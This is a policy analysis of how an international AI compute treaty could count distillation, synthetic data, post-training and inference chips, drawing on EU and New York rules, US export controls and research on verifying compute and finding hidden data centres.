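Better post-training has already changed how much compute a leading model needs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. OpenAI has not published the figures, so this is an outside estimate.

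Until 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for reasoning models then let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could cut pre-training to $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get the same result.

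A limit on training compute set between the amounts used for GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable GPT-5. This illustrates why sceptics call compute a poor measure of danger, but the effect may have been temporary. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI kept GPT-5 small because it was under pressure from competitors and lacked the time, data and computing for experiments to apply the new methods to a larger model. Epoch expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5, since post-training cannot keep growing so quickly and remain a small part of the total.

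The estimate also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so the experiments behind GPT-5 probably used more compute than those behind GPT-4.5. Those experiments would count against a ceiling on chip stocks but mostly not against a ceiling on training runs. Epoch AI leaves open whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its data.

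### One student model, three totals

Whether a model is legal can depend on the answer. Suppose a teacher model with 200 billion active parameters (the weights it uses for each token) generates 5 × 10^12 tokens of training data. Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter, so generating the data takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A student model with 20 billion parameters then trains on all of it. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the student's training takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP. If the teacher was trained on 10^13 tokens, its training took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

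| What the treaty counts | Student's total | Under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training only | 6 × 10^23 | Legal |
| Training and data generation | 2.6 × 10^24 | Illegal |
| Training, data generation and the teacher's training | 1.46 × 10^25 | Illegal |

At the standard rate, 1,000 H100s would spend 58 days generating the data and 17 days training the student. An inspector who watched only the training would miss more than three-quarters of the work. For any pair of models, if the student trains once on each token:

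**data generation ÷ student's training = teacher's parameters ÷ (3 × student's parameters)**

Generation therefore takes more compute than training whenever the teacher is more than three times the student's size. Selecting among the teacher's texts increases the compute needed further. If the developer keeps only one in ten, generating 5 × 10^12 usable tokens takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A treaty has to specify whether the rejected texts count, because a rule that ignored them would omit nine-tenths of the compute used for generation.

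Counting generation does less to restrain a model that learns from its own outputs. If the 20-billion-parameter model generated the data for a successor of the same size, generation would take only 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Generation and training together would take 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is within the ceiling even with generation counted. A second round would bring the total to 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but this would exceed the ceiling only if the rule added successive rounds together.

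Sharing the data could create another gap. If ten developers each trained a student on the same data and divided the compute used to generate it equally among their reports, each would report 2 × 10^23 FLOP for data and 6 × 10^23 for training. All ten models would be legal, although each had learned from the full set. To prevent this, every developer would have to count all the compute used to generate the data, even though the ten reports would then add up to more compute than was actually used.

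### The European rules

The European Union has the broadest counting rule of any threshold in force. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models count the compute used to generate synthetic data. Under that rule, the student's total would be at least 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The guidelines also count the original model's compute towards a distilled model's total, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A small model distilled from a large general-purpose model therefore counts as general-purpose too. If the same total decides whether a model poses systemic risk, the student's 1.46 × 10^25 FLOP would put it over the 10^25 threshold, although its own training used only 4 per cent of that.

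The rule is looser for companies that modify someone else's model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that they normally take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, that threshold is 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or 1,700 times MIRI's allowance for post-training. A third may be a sensible threshold for assigning a developer's duties, but it would be far too high for a ceiling meant to stop existing models from improving.

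The timing of oversight could also leave a gap. Ord says the EU threshold requires oversight only when a developer puts a model on the European market, so a company could use a powerful teacher model internally without outsiders knowing. Ansari cites research finding that the AI Act covers internal use with only narrow exceptions, but agrees that nobody has worked out what the duties would be in practice.

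### New York's distillation rule

New York's RAISE Act, a state law on advanced AI models, originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and models distilled from them if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). It defined distillation as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

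That definition had several gaps that treaty drafters should avoid. It covered only students smaller than their teachers, so it would have missed a student of equal size. It also required supervised learning, which would probably have excluded reinforcement learning in which the teacher only graded the student's attempts. The $5 million minimum corresponds to about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, at MIRI's estimate of about $1 million for 10^24 FLOP. The 20-billion-parameter student in the example would have cost about $2.6 million, including the data, so the definition would not have covered it however powerful its teacher was.

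Legislators have since removed the rule, so a model distilled from a frontier model no longer counts as one for that reason alone. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment brought the definition of a frontier model closer to California's and dropped both the cost threshold and the distillation clause.

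### MIRI's separate ceiling for post-training

The MIRI draft has a simpler rule, which forbids post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, whatever model they start from. This limits reinforcement learning on existing models, which the European one-third test would mostly leave unrestricted. How strict the rule is depends on whether the compute used to generate attempts counts toward the limit. INTELLECT-2 used four times as much compute for generating attempts as for updating weights. If inspectors counted only the updates, a developer with the same ratio could use a total of 5 × 10^23 FLOP under a ceiling of 10^23.

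The separate ceiling for post-training also gives developers a reason to train a new model instead of fine-tuning an existing one. Fine-tuning a 20-billion-parameter model on the 5 × 10^12 tokens in the example would take 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times the post-training ceiling. Training a new model of the same size on the same data would take the same amount of compute but fall under the main ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would have to approve a run of that size and could refuse it if they saw that most of the data came from a much stronger model, but the numerical limits alone would not require them to.

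Small post-training runs can be valuable too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* found that some post-training improvements raised performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while using less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. One per cent of the 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1 is 4 × 10^22, which is within MIRI's ceiling. R1 has already had a lot of post-training, so further runs would probably improve it less, but the ceiling would still allow them.

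### Outputs bought from other companies

A developer can train on the outputs of another company's model instead of building its own teacher model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It says they used the answers as training data and to create tasks for reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers. These claims remain allegations, because the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls against China.

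Even if the allegation is true, counting the compute used to generate those answers would have made little difference. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens and the teacher had 200 billion active parameters, all 16 million exchanges would have taken about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, just over 1 per cent of MIRI's ceiling for a training run. Most of the answers' value comes from the teacher's training, so a rule that counts only data generation misses most of what the student gains.

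Adding the teacher's training compute, as the European guidelines and Aguirre's accounting do, would address this. But the buyer often cannot know that figure, because AI companies rarely publish the size or training compute of their best models. The European guidelines have fallback thresholds for a company that modifies a model and cannot estimate the original model's training compute. A treaty could assign an agreed total to each major model, as START assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile.

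A rule that counts a large model's training compute toward any student model trained on its outputs would also have to set a minimum amount of output used. Otherwise a student trained on a few hundred of the large model's answers would inherit its entire training total and become illegal. Ordinary web pages now contain AI-written text, so without a minimum almost every new language model would exceed a low ceiling.

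Sellers could help enforce the limits by reporting customers who collect unusually large numbers of similar answers. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training its model, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. Detection is harder when buyers use resellers. Anthropic says one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the traffic with requests from ordinary customers.

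### Data made before the agreement

A government that expected a treaty could generate data in advance. At the standard rate, 100,000 H100s would need 14 hours to produce the 5 × 10^12 tokens in the example. In the 120 days that the MIRI draft gives governments to register their clusters, the same chips could produce about 200 such sets. One set would take up about 20 terabytes as plain text, which fits on a large hard drive, so chip inspectors would have no way to find it.

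Negotiators could agree to count all the compute used to generate synthetic data, however old the data is, but inspectors would first need to identify it. A developer could hide synthetic text by removing records of its origin or mixing it with human writing. Requiring developers to document the source of every large data set would make cheating riskier, because inspectors could question staff and compare the documents with the data. Under the treaty, inspectors could assume that a large model had written any text without a credible source.

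Stockpiled data would only partly free a developer from the run ceiling, because the student model would still have to train on it. At six operations per parameter per token, a 20-billion-parameter model reaches 10^24 FLOP after 8.3 × 10^12 tokens. Better data can make those operations more productive but doesn't increase the number allowed. The stockpile would also gradually become outdated if developers found better teacher models, and a ceiling on chip stocks would limit how much new data a country could generate to replace it.

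## Should inference chips count for less?

Governments might reject a ceiling on chip stocks because it also restricts the chips that serve customers. Negotiators could soften the ceiling by exempting inference chips, which are designed mainly to run models, or by counting each one as a fraction of a training chip. Both options rely on these chips being poor at training. That holds fairly well for pre-training on some of them, but reinforcement learning involves a lot of inference, which they do well.

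### What makes a chip better at running models

To produce one token, a chip reads every weight the model uses from memory and performs about two operations with each. The reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. For a chip serving a single user, this sets an upper limit on speed:

**tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights in use**

An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second from memory. With a model of 70 billion weights at one byte each, it can produce at most 48 tokens a second, using about a third of 1 per cent of its peak arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H20, made for the Chinese market, has only about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed but reads 4 terabytes a second, so its limit is 57 tokens a second. IFP's *The H20 Problem*, a paper by a Washington think tank that wanted to stop H20 exports, likewise puts the chip's advantage in inference at 20 per cent.

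A chip that serves many users at once can use each weight it reads for all of them, so arithmetic speed matters more in a busy data centre. It matters most in training, where the chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights.

Training also takes more memory than inference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, explains that full fine-tuning needs memory for the weights, intermediate results and the optimiser's records, which guide each update and take up several times as much space as the weights. But a large memory helps with inference too. One 30-billion-weight model takes up about 62 gigabytes, so it fits on an 80-gigabyte H100 for inference but not on the older 40-gigabyte A100.

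Fast links between groups of chips are a better way to distinguish training chips from inference chips, because copies of a model that serve separate customers don't need to exchange data. Numerical precision is less reliable. A finished model often works well with its weights rounded to 4 bits, while training adds up many tiny changes that rounding can lose. But developers are learning to train with less precision, and DeepSeek did much of V3's training with 8-bit numbers.

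Software is probably the worst basis for a treaty category, because engineers can improve it after inspectors have counted the chip. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer to train on Western chips for at least a few years. They increasingly run finished models on domestic chips, according to the technology news site TechSpot. It also reports that Huawei has placed engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters to encourage wider use of Huawei chips.

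### Do the makers' categories hold?

The table gives the specifications that the makers announced. Arithmetic speed is for 8-bit numbers, in units of 10^15 FLOP/s.

| Chip | What the maker promotes it for | Arithmetic speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Training and inference | 2.0 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia H20 | Mainly inference | 0.3 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
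| Google Ironwood | Inference, and also training | 4.6 | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Reading prompts, recommendations | 1.0 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Producing answers, training | 1.0 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |

Huawei's two chips contain the same processor with different memory. The company groups generating answers, the core of inference, with training because both benefit from fast memory. A treaty that counted the 950PR for less would be giving it a lower weight for its slower memory, even though Huawei also sells the same processor for training.

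Nvidia's Rubin CPX, announced in September 2025, is designed to process long prompts. A chip can process all the tokens in a prompt at once, so this work needs fast arithmetic more than fast memory. Pre-training also needs fast arithmetic. The CPX has cheaper memory and lacks Nvidia's fast chip-to-chip links, which would hinder a large training run, but negotiators would need tests to know by how much.

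Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. In April 2025 it introduced Ironwood as the first TPU for the "age of inference", but it also offers the chip for large-scale training and can join 9,216 of them in one system. An exemption for chips marketed for inference would therefore have covered a chip more than twice as fast as an H100.

### How chip designs followed the export rules

A chipmaker can design around a rule that divides chips by their specifications, as Nvidia did with US export controls. The October 2022 rule restricted chips that exceeded limits on both total processing performance (TPP) and the speed of their links. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but slower links. Gregory Allen told Congress that companies could legally export these chips to China for about a year, and that Nvidia's sales there in that time,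 including other products, exceeded $9 billion. DeepSeek says it trained its models on H800s.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) concluded that some unrestricted chips were nearly as useful for training as restricted ones. The bureau dropped the limit on link speed and added a new measure:

**performance density = TPP ÷ area of the processor in square millimetres**

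The density test was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials expected the change to cover the A800 and H800. A second tier, with lighter requirements, covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 would avoid both tiers only if it had more than 2,500 square millimetres of advanced silicon, about three times as much as an H100.

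According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies also have to add up the TPP of all the chips on one circuit board. Four chips with a TPP of 1,500 each would therefore count as 6,000 on one board.

Nvidia's next design, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400, and a density of about 2.9, under 3.2. Since the rule no longer limited links or memory bandwidth, the H20 kept the H100's full link speed and had faster memory. Nvidia had met the first rule by slowing the links on fast chips, but it met the second by reducing the chip's computing speed.

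The bureau then restricted certain types of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), but IFP pointed out that the rule covered memory sold separately and left out memory already attached to a chip. IFP proposed adding memory bandwidth to the chip thresholds. The January rule on H200 sales uses memory bandwidth, covering only chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

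A treaty discount would give designers a similar target. If chips below some training speed counted as a quarter of a chip, makers would build chips just below that speed and improve whatever the definition left out. Definitions based on a chip's intended purpose can also miss chips that are used for training. The 2023 rule treats chips more leniently if their makers do not design or market them for data centres. CSET says this test depends on the chip's features and marketing material. Most contributors to the Pluralis-8B training run used consumer graphics cards of this general kind.

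### Training on chips sold for inference

There is little public evidence of large pre-training runs on H20s. IFP infers from Tencent's own reports that the company may have used them to train its Hunyuan-Large model. US rules on supercomputers limited Chinese sites to about 2,700 H20s, and IFP calculates that training Hunyuan-Large within that limit would have taken at least four months, which is slow but quite feasible.

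The evidence for Chinese-made chips is similar. Zuhair, in *Alibaba’s AI Chip Reportedly Competes With NVIDIA’s H20*, cites reports that Alibaba already trains models on its own chip and that the chip performs at about the H20's level. Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Because these are company claims and press reports, they only suggest that such training is possible and don't show how efficient it is.

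The evidence is better for reinforcement learning, in which some chips generate attempts at tasks (called rollouts) and others update the weights. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an open model, explains that post-training makes poor use of a chip's arithmetic speed because it involves generating so many rollouts, synchronising often and using small batches.

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL-Hex*, measured how H20s and H800s perform at each stage on models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. They compared the cost per token, using rental prices of $1.85 an hour for an H20 and $5.28 for an H800. Dividing out the prices gives the speed of each chip:

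| Stage | Cheaper chip per token | H20's speed as a share of the H800's |
|---|---|---|
| Generating attempts | H20, by a factor of 2.72 | 95% |
| Updating weights | H800, by a factor of 3.12 | 11% |

An H20 is therefore almost a full substitute for an H800 in generation but a very poor one in updates. Yan and colleagues also compared three groups of chips with similar total rental costs: 32 H800s, 88 H20s, and a mixture of 24 of each. The mixed group used its H20s for generation and its H800s for updates, and finished at least 1.49 times as fast as either of the others. This is close to the gain expected from the table. At 95 per cent of an H800 each, the 24 H20s would add the equivalent of 23 H800s to the 24 real ones, making the group 1.46 times as powerful as 32 H800s.

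Their fuller experiments found somewhat smaller gains, between 1.31 and 1.5 times for the same budget. The models were small and the tasks were all mathematical, so the exact shares may not hold for the largest runs. But the reason for the result is general, and other engineers are building on it. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) describes a system that schedules generation across mixed types of chip, giving each type the work it does best.

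### A ceiling of one million with a quarter count

Suppose a treaty limits a country to a count of one million, in which each training chip counts as one and each inference chip as a quarter. The country holds 500,000 training chips and 2 million inference chips:

**counted total = 500,000 + (2,000,000 × 0.25) = 1,000,000**

This exactly fills the ceiling. If inference chips can train at 60 per cent of a training chip's speed, the real total is much higher:

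**training capacity = 500,000 + (2,000,000 × 0.6) = 1,700,000**

The 60 per cent is an assumption, and the H20 figures show why no single percentage is adequate. The next table uses the same holdings and changes only the efficiency, treating an H800 as one training chip.

| Inference chip's efficiency | Training capacity |
|---|---|
| 11%, as for an H20 updating weights | 720,000 |
| 25%, the same as the discount | 1,000,000 |
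| 60% | 1,700,000 |
| 95%, as for an H20 generating attempts | 2,400,000 |

Counting an H20 as a quarter of a chip is stricter than necessary for pre-training but far too generous for reinforcement learning. A country could use its 500,000 training chips for updates and its 2 million inference chips for generation, giving it 3.8 times as much capacity for generation as for updates. INTELLECT-2 used about four times as much compute for generation as for updates, so a similar run could keep nearly all the chips busy.

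START I counted some bombers at a fraction of their load because they were too slow for a surprise attack. The H20 is slow at updating weights, which is a comparable reason for a discount, but that reason no longer applies if the owner has enough other chips to do the updates.

A treaty may also discount inference chips unintentionally. If it counts chips by TPP, an H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100. IFP's paper was a response to Chinese orders for about 1.3 million H20s, which equal 195,000 H100s by TPP but 1.56 million by IFP's figure for inference speed. Counting the H20s at a quarter of their TPP would reduce the total to about 49,000 H100s.

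Negotiators could avoid this by counting each chip by its arithmetic speed or its memory, whichever gives the higher number. The MIRI draft does this for unmonitored clusters, which it limits to 16 H100-equivalents. That limit would allow 106 H20s if the draft counted only speed, but it allows 13 because the draft also counts memory.

### Four ways to count inference chips

The table compares the main options, still assuming 60 per cent efficiency for chips designed for inference. The last column gives the most training capacity a country could assemble while staying within its count.

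| Treaty rule | What the country may hold | Most training capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | 1 million training chips and any number of inference chips | Unlimited |
| Quarter count | Any mixture that counts as 1 million, up to 4 million inference chips | 2.4 million |
| Separate sublimit | 2.5 million chips, of which at most 500,000 may be training chips | 1.7 million |
| Equal count with credit | 1 million chips, or up to 4 million if all are under verified limits | 1 million, or 4 million if the limits fail |

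A full exemption would be the easiest rule for industry to accept, but it would weaken the ceiling the most. Even chips as weak as the H20 are powerful in large numbers. If each H20 counts as 11 per cent of an H800, the 1.3 million in the Chinese orders would equal about 143,000 H800s. If their owners could connect them without further losses, the chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 20 days at the standard rate.

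The quarter count limits the total but lets a country choose the mixture. Exchanging all 500,000 training chips for another 2 million inference chips would leave the count unchanged and raise training capacity from 1.7 million to 2.4 million. This happens whenever the chips are better at training than the discount assumes:

**most training capacity = ceiling × efficiency ÷ discount**

A discount of 0.6 would remove the gain, but it would let the country keep only 833,000 inference chips alongside its 500,000 training chips. Better training methods could restore the gain, so a treaty would need regular tests of each type of chip and a way to change how much each type counts.

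A sublimit prevents the exchange. The country can replace training chips with inference chips, which lowers its training capacity, but it cannot have more than 2.5 million chips in total. Its worst case is therefore fixed as long as the efficiency estimate is right. A sublimit still requires sorting chips into two categories, which would recreate the incentives that led Nvidia to design the H800 and H20 to fit within US export limits. Misclassifying a chip like Ironwood would matter more than misclassifying one like the H20.

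An agreement could avoid classifying chips as inference or training chips by counting every chip as one, with a credit for owners who accept limits on how their chips can be used, such as slow links to other groups of chips. Owners would have a reason to accept monitoring, and any owner who refused inspectors would lose the credit. Export policy has something similar on a small scale. IFP proposes lighter controls for chips that can report their location, and notes that one US export authorisation already required this feature.

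But the restricted chips could be ordinary H100s, which would train at full speed once their owner reconnected them. If each counted as a quarter of a chip, a country could break out to 4 million, compared with 2.4 million if the chips were inefficient by design. If each counted as half a chip, the most a country could reach is 2 million. Counting them for much less makes sense only if the limits would take a long time to remove or if other governments would quickly notice their removal. Until inspectors are assured of one or the other, a sublimit is the safer concession.

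### Could inspectors confirm that chips only run models?

Inspectors could already identify the chips in a building, test samples for speed and memory, and check the cables between groups of chips. Establishing what the chips compute is much harder, because training and inference both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers.

Limits on the links between groups of chips work best against ordinary pre-training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that they may not work against reinforcement learning or LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged, though they tested neither. The combination probably worries them because it can require so little data to be sent. Chips that generate attempts need regular copies of the updated model, because attempts by an outdated version are less useful. Sending 70 gigabytes of weights at the proposed limit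 of one megabyte a second would take 19 hours. If LoRA trained only 0.1 per cent as many weights, stored at two bytes each, an update would be 140 megabytes and take less than two and a half minutes. The chips would send out their attempts as text, as they do with answers to customers.

The prototype also had an alarm for traffic above 2 gigabytes in an hour, but 14 such updates would not trigger it. Its monitor took readings only every 15 seconds, so it could miss short bursts.

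These limits also don't stop training inside a group. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 well-connected chips. If those were H100s, they could pass MIRI's post-training ceiling of 10^23 FLOP in 23 days and its main ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months. Smaller groups would reduce that risk, but large models need many chips to run.

For a stronger check, inspectors could examine the work itself. An operator could keep a log of prompts and answers, and inspectors could rerun a sample on other machines to see whether the results matched. This would require mutually trusted computers, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They also think identifying work from power use alone would probably be difficult if a government were trying to deceive inspectors. An accurate log could show that a chip had produced certain answers, but not whether the developer later trained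 a model on them.

Chips that physically could not train would make much of this unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart list inference-only chips among the mechanisms whose development has to start early, and say most of the verification methods they studied need years of further research. The metered chips that Aguirre proposes in *Keep the Future Human* would need a reliable way to tell training from inference in order to limit only training.

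Inspectors might instead add up the hours they could verify and show that too few unverified hours remained for a forbidden run. But with 2 million inference chips, even accounting for 95 per cent of the chips' time would leave the equivalent of 100,000 chips running all year. At 60 per cent efficiency and the standard rate, those chips could perform 7.6 × 10^26 FLOP. At the H20's 11 per cent efficiency, they could still perform about 1.4 × 10^26.

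## How small a hidden chip holding can inspectors find?

Inspectors can check only the chips they know about. A government that wanted to break a treaty could leave some chips off its declaration, and others would have to find them or notice from records that they were missing. Smaller holdings are harder to detect, which is a problem for low limits on training runs because even a small holding can be enough for a run that exceeds the limit.

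Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of any compute treaty into three tasks:

- keep monitored chips within the rules
- bring every new chip under monitoring
- find existing chips that nobody has declared

They expect governments could manage the first two, since in the worst case inspectors could cut the power to a monitored facility and governments could halt production at the few factories that make advanced chips. If governments tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty began. But that search gets harder as the compute needed for a violation falls. Treaty drafters also give it less attention. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two (Aguirre's and the "Compute Pause Button") include no measures for finding hidden sites.

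### What gives a data centre away

From above, data centres differ from other buildings mainly in their cooling equipment. A building with 10,000 H100s might cover only 2,000 square metres, but it gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, so it needs cooling towers or large chiller plants. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a 2,000-square-metre building would stand out.

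A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and needs only ordinary air-conditioning units.

Electricity records are less distinctive. A power company can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines can use as much. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts.

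Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers could find most undisguised sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. They think that if a government hid a site, others could not rule out a holding of 10,000 to 100,000, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

### How good is the evidence for 10,000 chips?

The figure of 10,000 rests largely on one test, published by Joshua Clymer in 2025, of a computer program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in a small sample. It missed all four smaller sites, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

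Since the sample included nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the program's real limit could be as low as a few thousand H100s. Four misses are too few to show that it would fail on most small sites. A high success rate on large sites is useful only if the program doesn't also flag thousands of ordinary buildings, because someone has to check each one. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

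The detection limit also depends more on a site's heat and power use than on its computing speed. If new chips do twice as much work per watt, a 10-megawatt site can hold 20,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. The smallest detectable holding, measured in H100-equivalents, would then double even if the satellites and software stayed the same.

Scher and colleagues are more confident. They think sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably locate sites with as few as about 10,000. They expect the search for large sites to take only days or weeks.

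The two papers differ partly because Scher and colleagues have intelligence services in mind, while Koopmanschap and Barten rely on public research. Companies also built most of today's large sites openly, with permits and press releases, so a government could not easily hide them now. A site that a government kept secret from the start would be harder to find, and the newer paper's caution seems justified for such sites. The Institute for Progress recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute unilaterally, which suggests it doubts their present methods are good enough.

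### What 10,000 hidden chips could train

At the standard rate, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second. The number of hidden chips needed to reach a run ceiling in a given time is:

**hidden chips = run ceiling ÷ (effective speed per chip × time available)**

| Run ceiling | Time for 10,000 hidden H100s | Time for 100,000 hidden H100s | Hidden H100s needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
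| 10^24 FLOP | 2.9 days | 7 hours | 79 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 2.9 days | 790 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 289 days | 29 days | 7,900 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 7.9 years | 289 days | 79,000 |

To enforce MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP by searching alone, inspectors would have to find nearly every group of 79 or more H100s, or accept that someone could exceed the ceiling within a year. The satellite evidence doesn't suggest they could find groups that small. Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP is much easier to enforce, because a secret run of that size would need either a site that is difficult to hide or many years.

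Hidden chips could be split among several sites that train one model together. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, and they think power use is not a good way to find a site that small. Inspectors would therefore need to know the total number of missing chips as well as the size of the largest hidden site.

A higher ceiling is easier to enforce, but not necessarily safer. Under Aguirre's ceiling, a company could legally train a model with 10^26 FLOP if it met his plan's conditions for runs above 10^25. Under MIRI's lower ceiling, a cheater with 10,000 hidden chips would need 289 days to train the same model and would have to avoid discovery throughout. A low ceiling gives inspectors extra time only if dangerous abilities appear well above it. The same cheater would need about four years to reach abilities that first appear at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but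 only three days to reach any that appear just above 10^24.

Better algorithms would shorten these times. At the rate of progress MIRI assumes, a run that takes four years today would take about 54 days three years from now.

### How many chips are missing from the accounts?

If inspectors cannot find a small holding directly, they have to notice that its chips are missing. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimates of who owns the world's AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78 per cent, to individual companies. It attributed 1.12 million to China as a group and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners combined.

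Most of those other owners are probably not hiding anything. Epoch AI says they include small cloud companies, government-backed projects and research laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very loose, because a million H100s would draw about a gigawatt, while CoreWeave, the largest of those cloud companies, has 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity.

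Inspectors may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's map of large data centres covered only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips. The map was never meant to be complete, and Epoch AI told 404 Media, in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing power.

Errors in the accounts can be as large as the gap the accounts are meant to reveal. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error in its count of Oracle's Nvidia chips that had inflated both the group of other owners and the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or around 5 per cent of all AI computing capacity.

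The figure of 20.2 million is out of date, because it roughly matches Epoch AI's estimate of the world's stock, in H100-equivalents, at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If the world's stock has doubled since 2025 and 5 per cent of it is still unaccounted for, the gap is now about 2 million H100-equivalents.

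Even on the older total, governments would have to account for 99.95 per cent of all chips to prove from records alone that nobody was hiding 10,000, and 99.9996 per cent to rule out a hidden group of 79. Missing chips are dangerous only if someone brings them together or links them, so a gap of 10,000 would not prove that a secret cluster existed, though inspectors would have no way to rule one out.

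### What smuggling reveals about the records

American export controls offer some evidence of how many chips can go missing from existing records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) tallies public allegations of diverted or missing chips at nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Some of these allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China. But Epoch AI thinks most smuggling goes unnoticed, and estimates the true total at 660,000, with a 90 per cent chance that it lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

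The estimate depends heavily on what share of smuggling journalists and prosecutors have discovered. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, within a range of 10 to 80 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its separate estimate, based on the number of dealers in China and the size of their sales, gave a similar result. Even the low end of the combined range is 29 times the size of the smallest site that Koopmanschap and Barten think searchers could usually find.

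In one respect, this is a harder test than inspectors would face under a treaty, because selling these chips is legal inside China and the Chinese government had no reason to look for them. If China joined a treaty, it would have to declare them. The chips' owners might refuse to cooperate if that meant admitting to a breach of American law, so negotiators would probably have to offer an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date.

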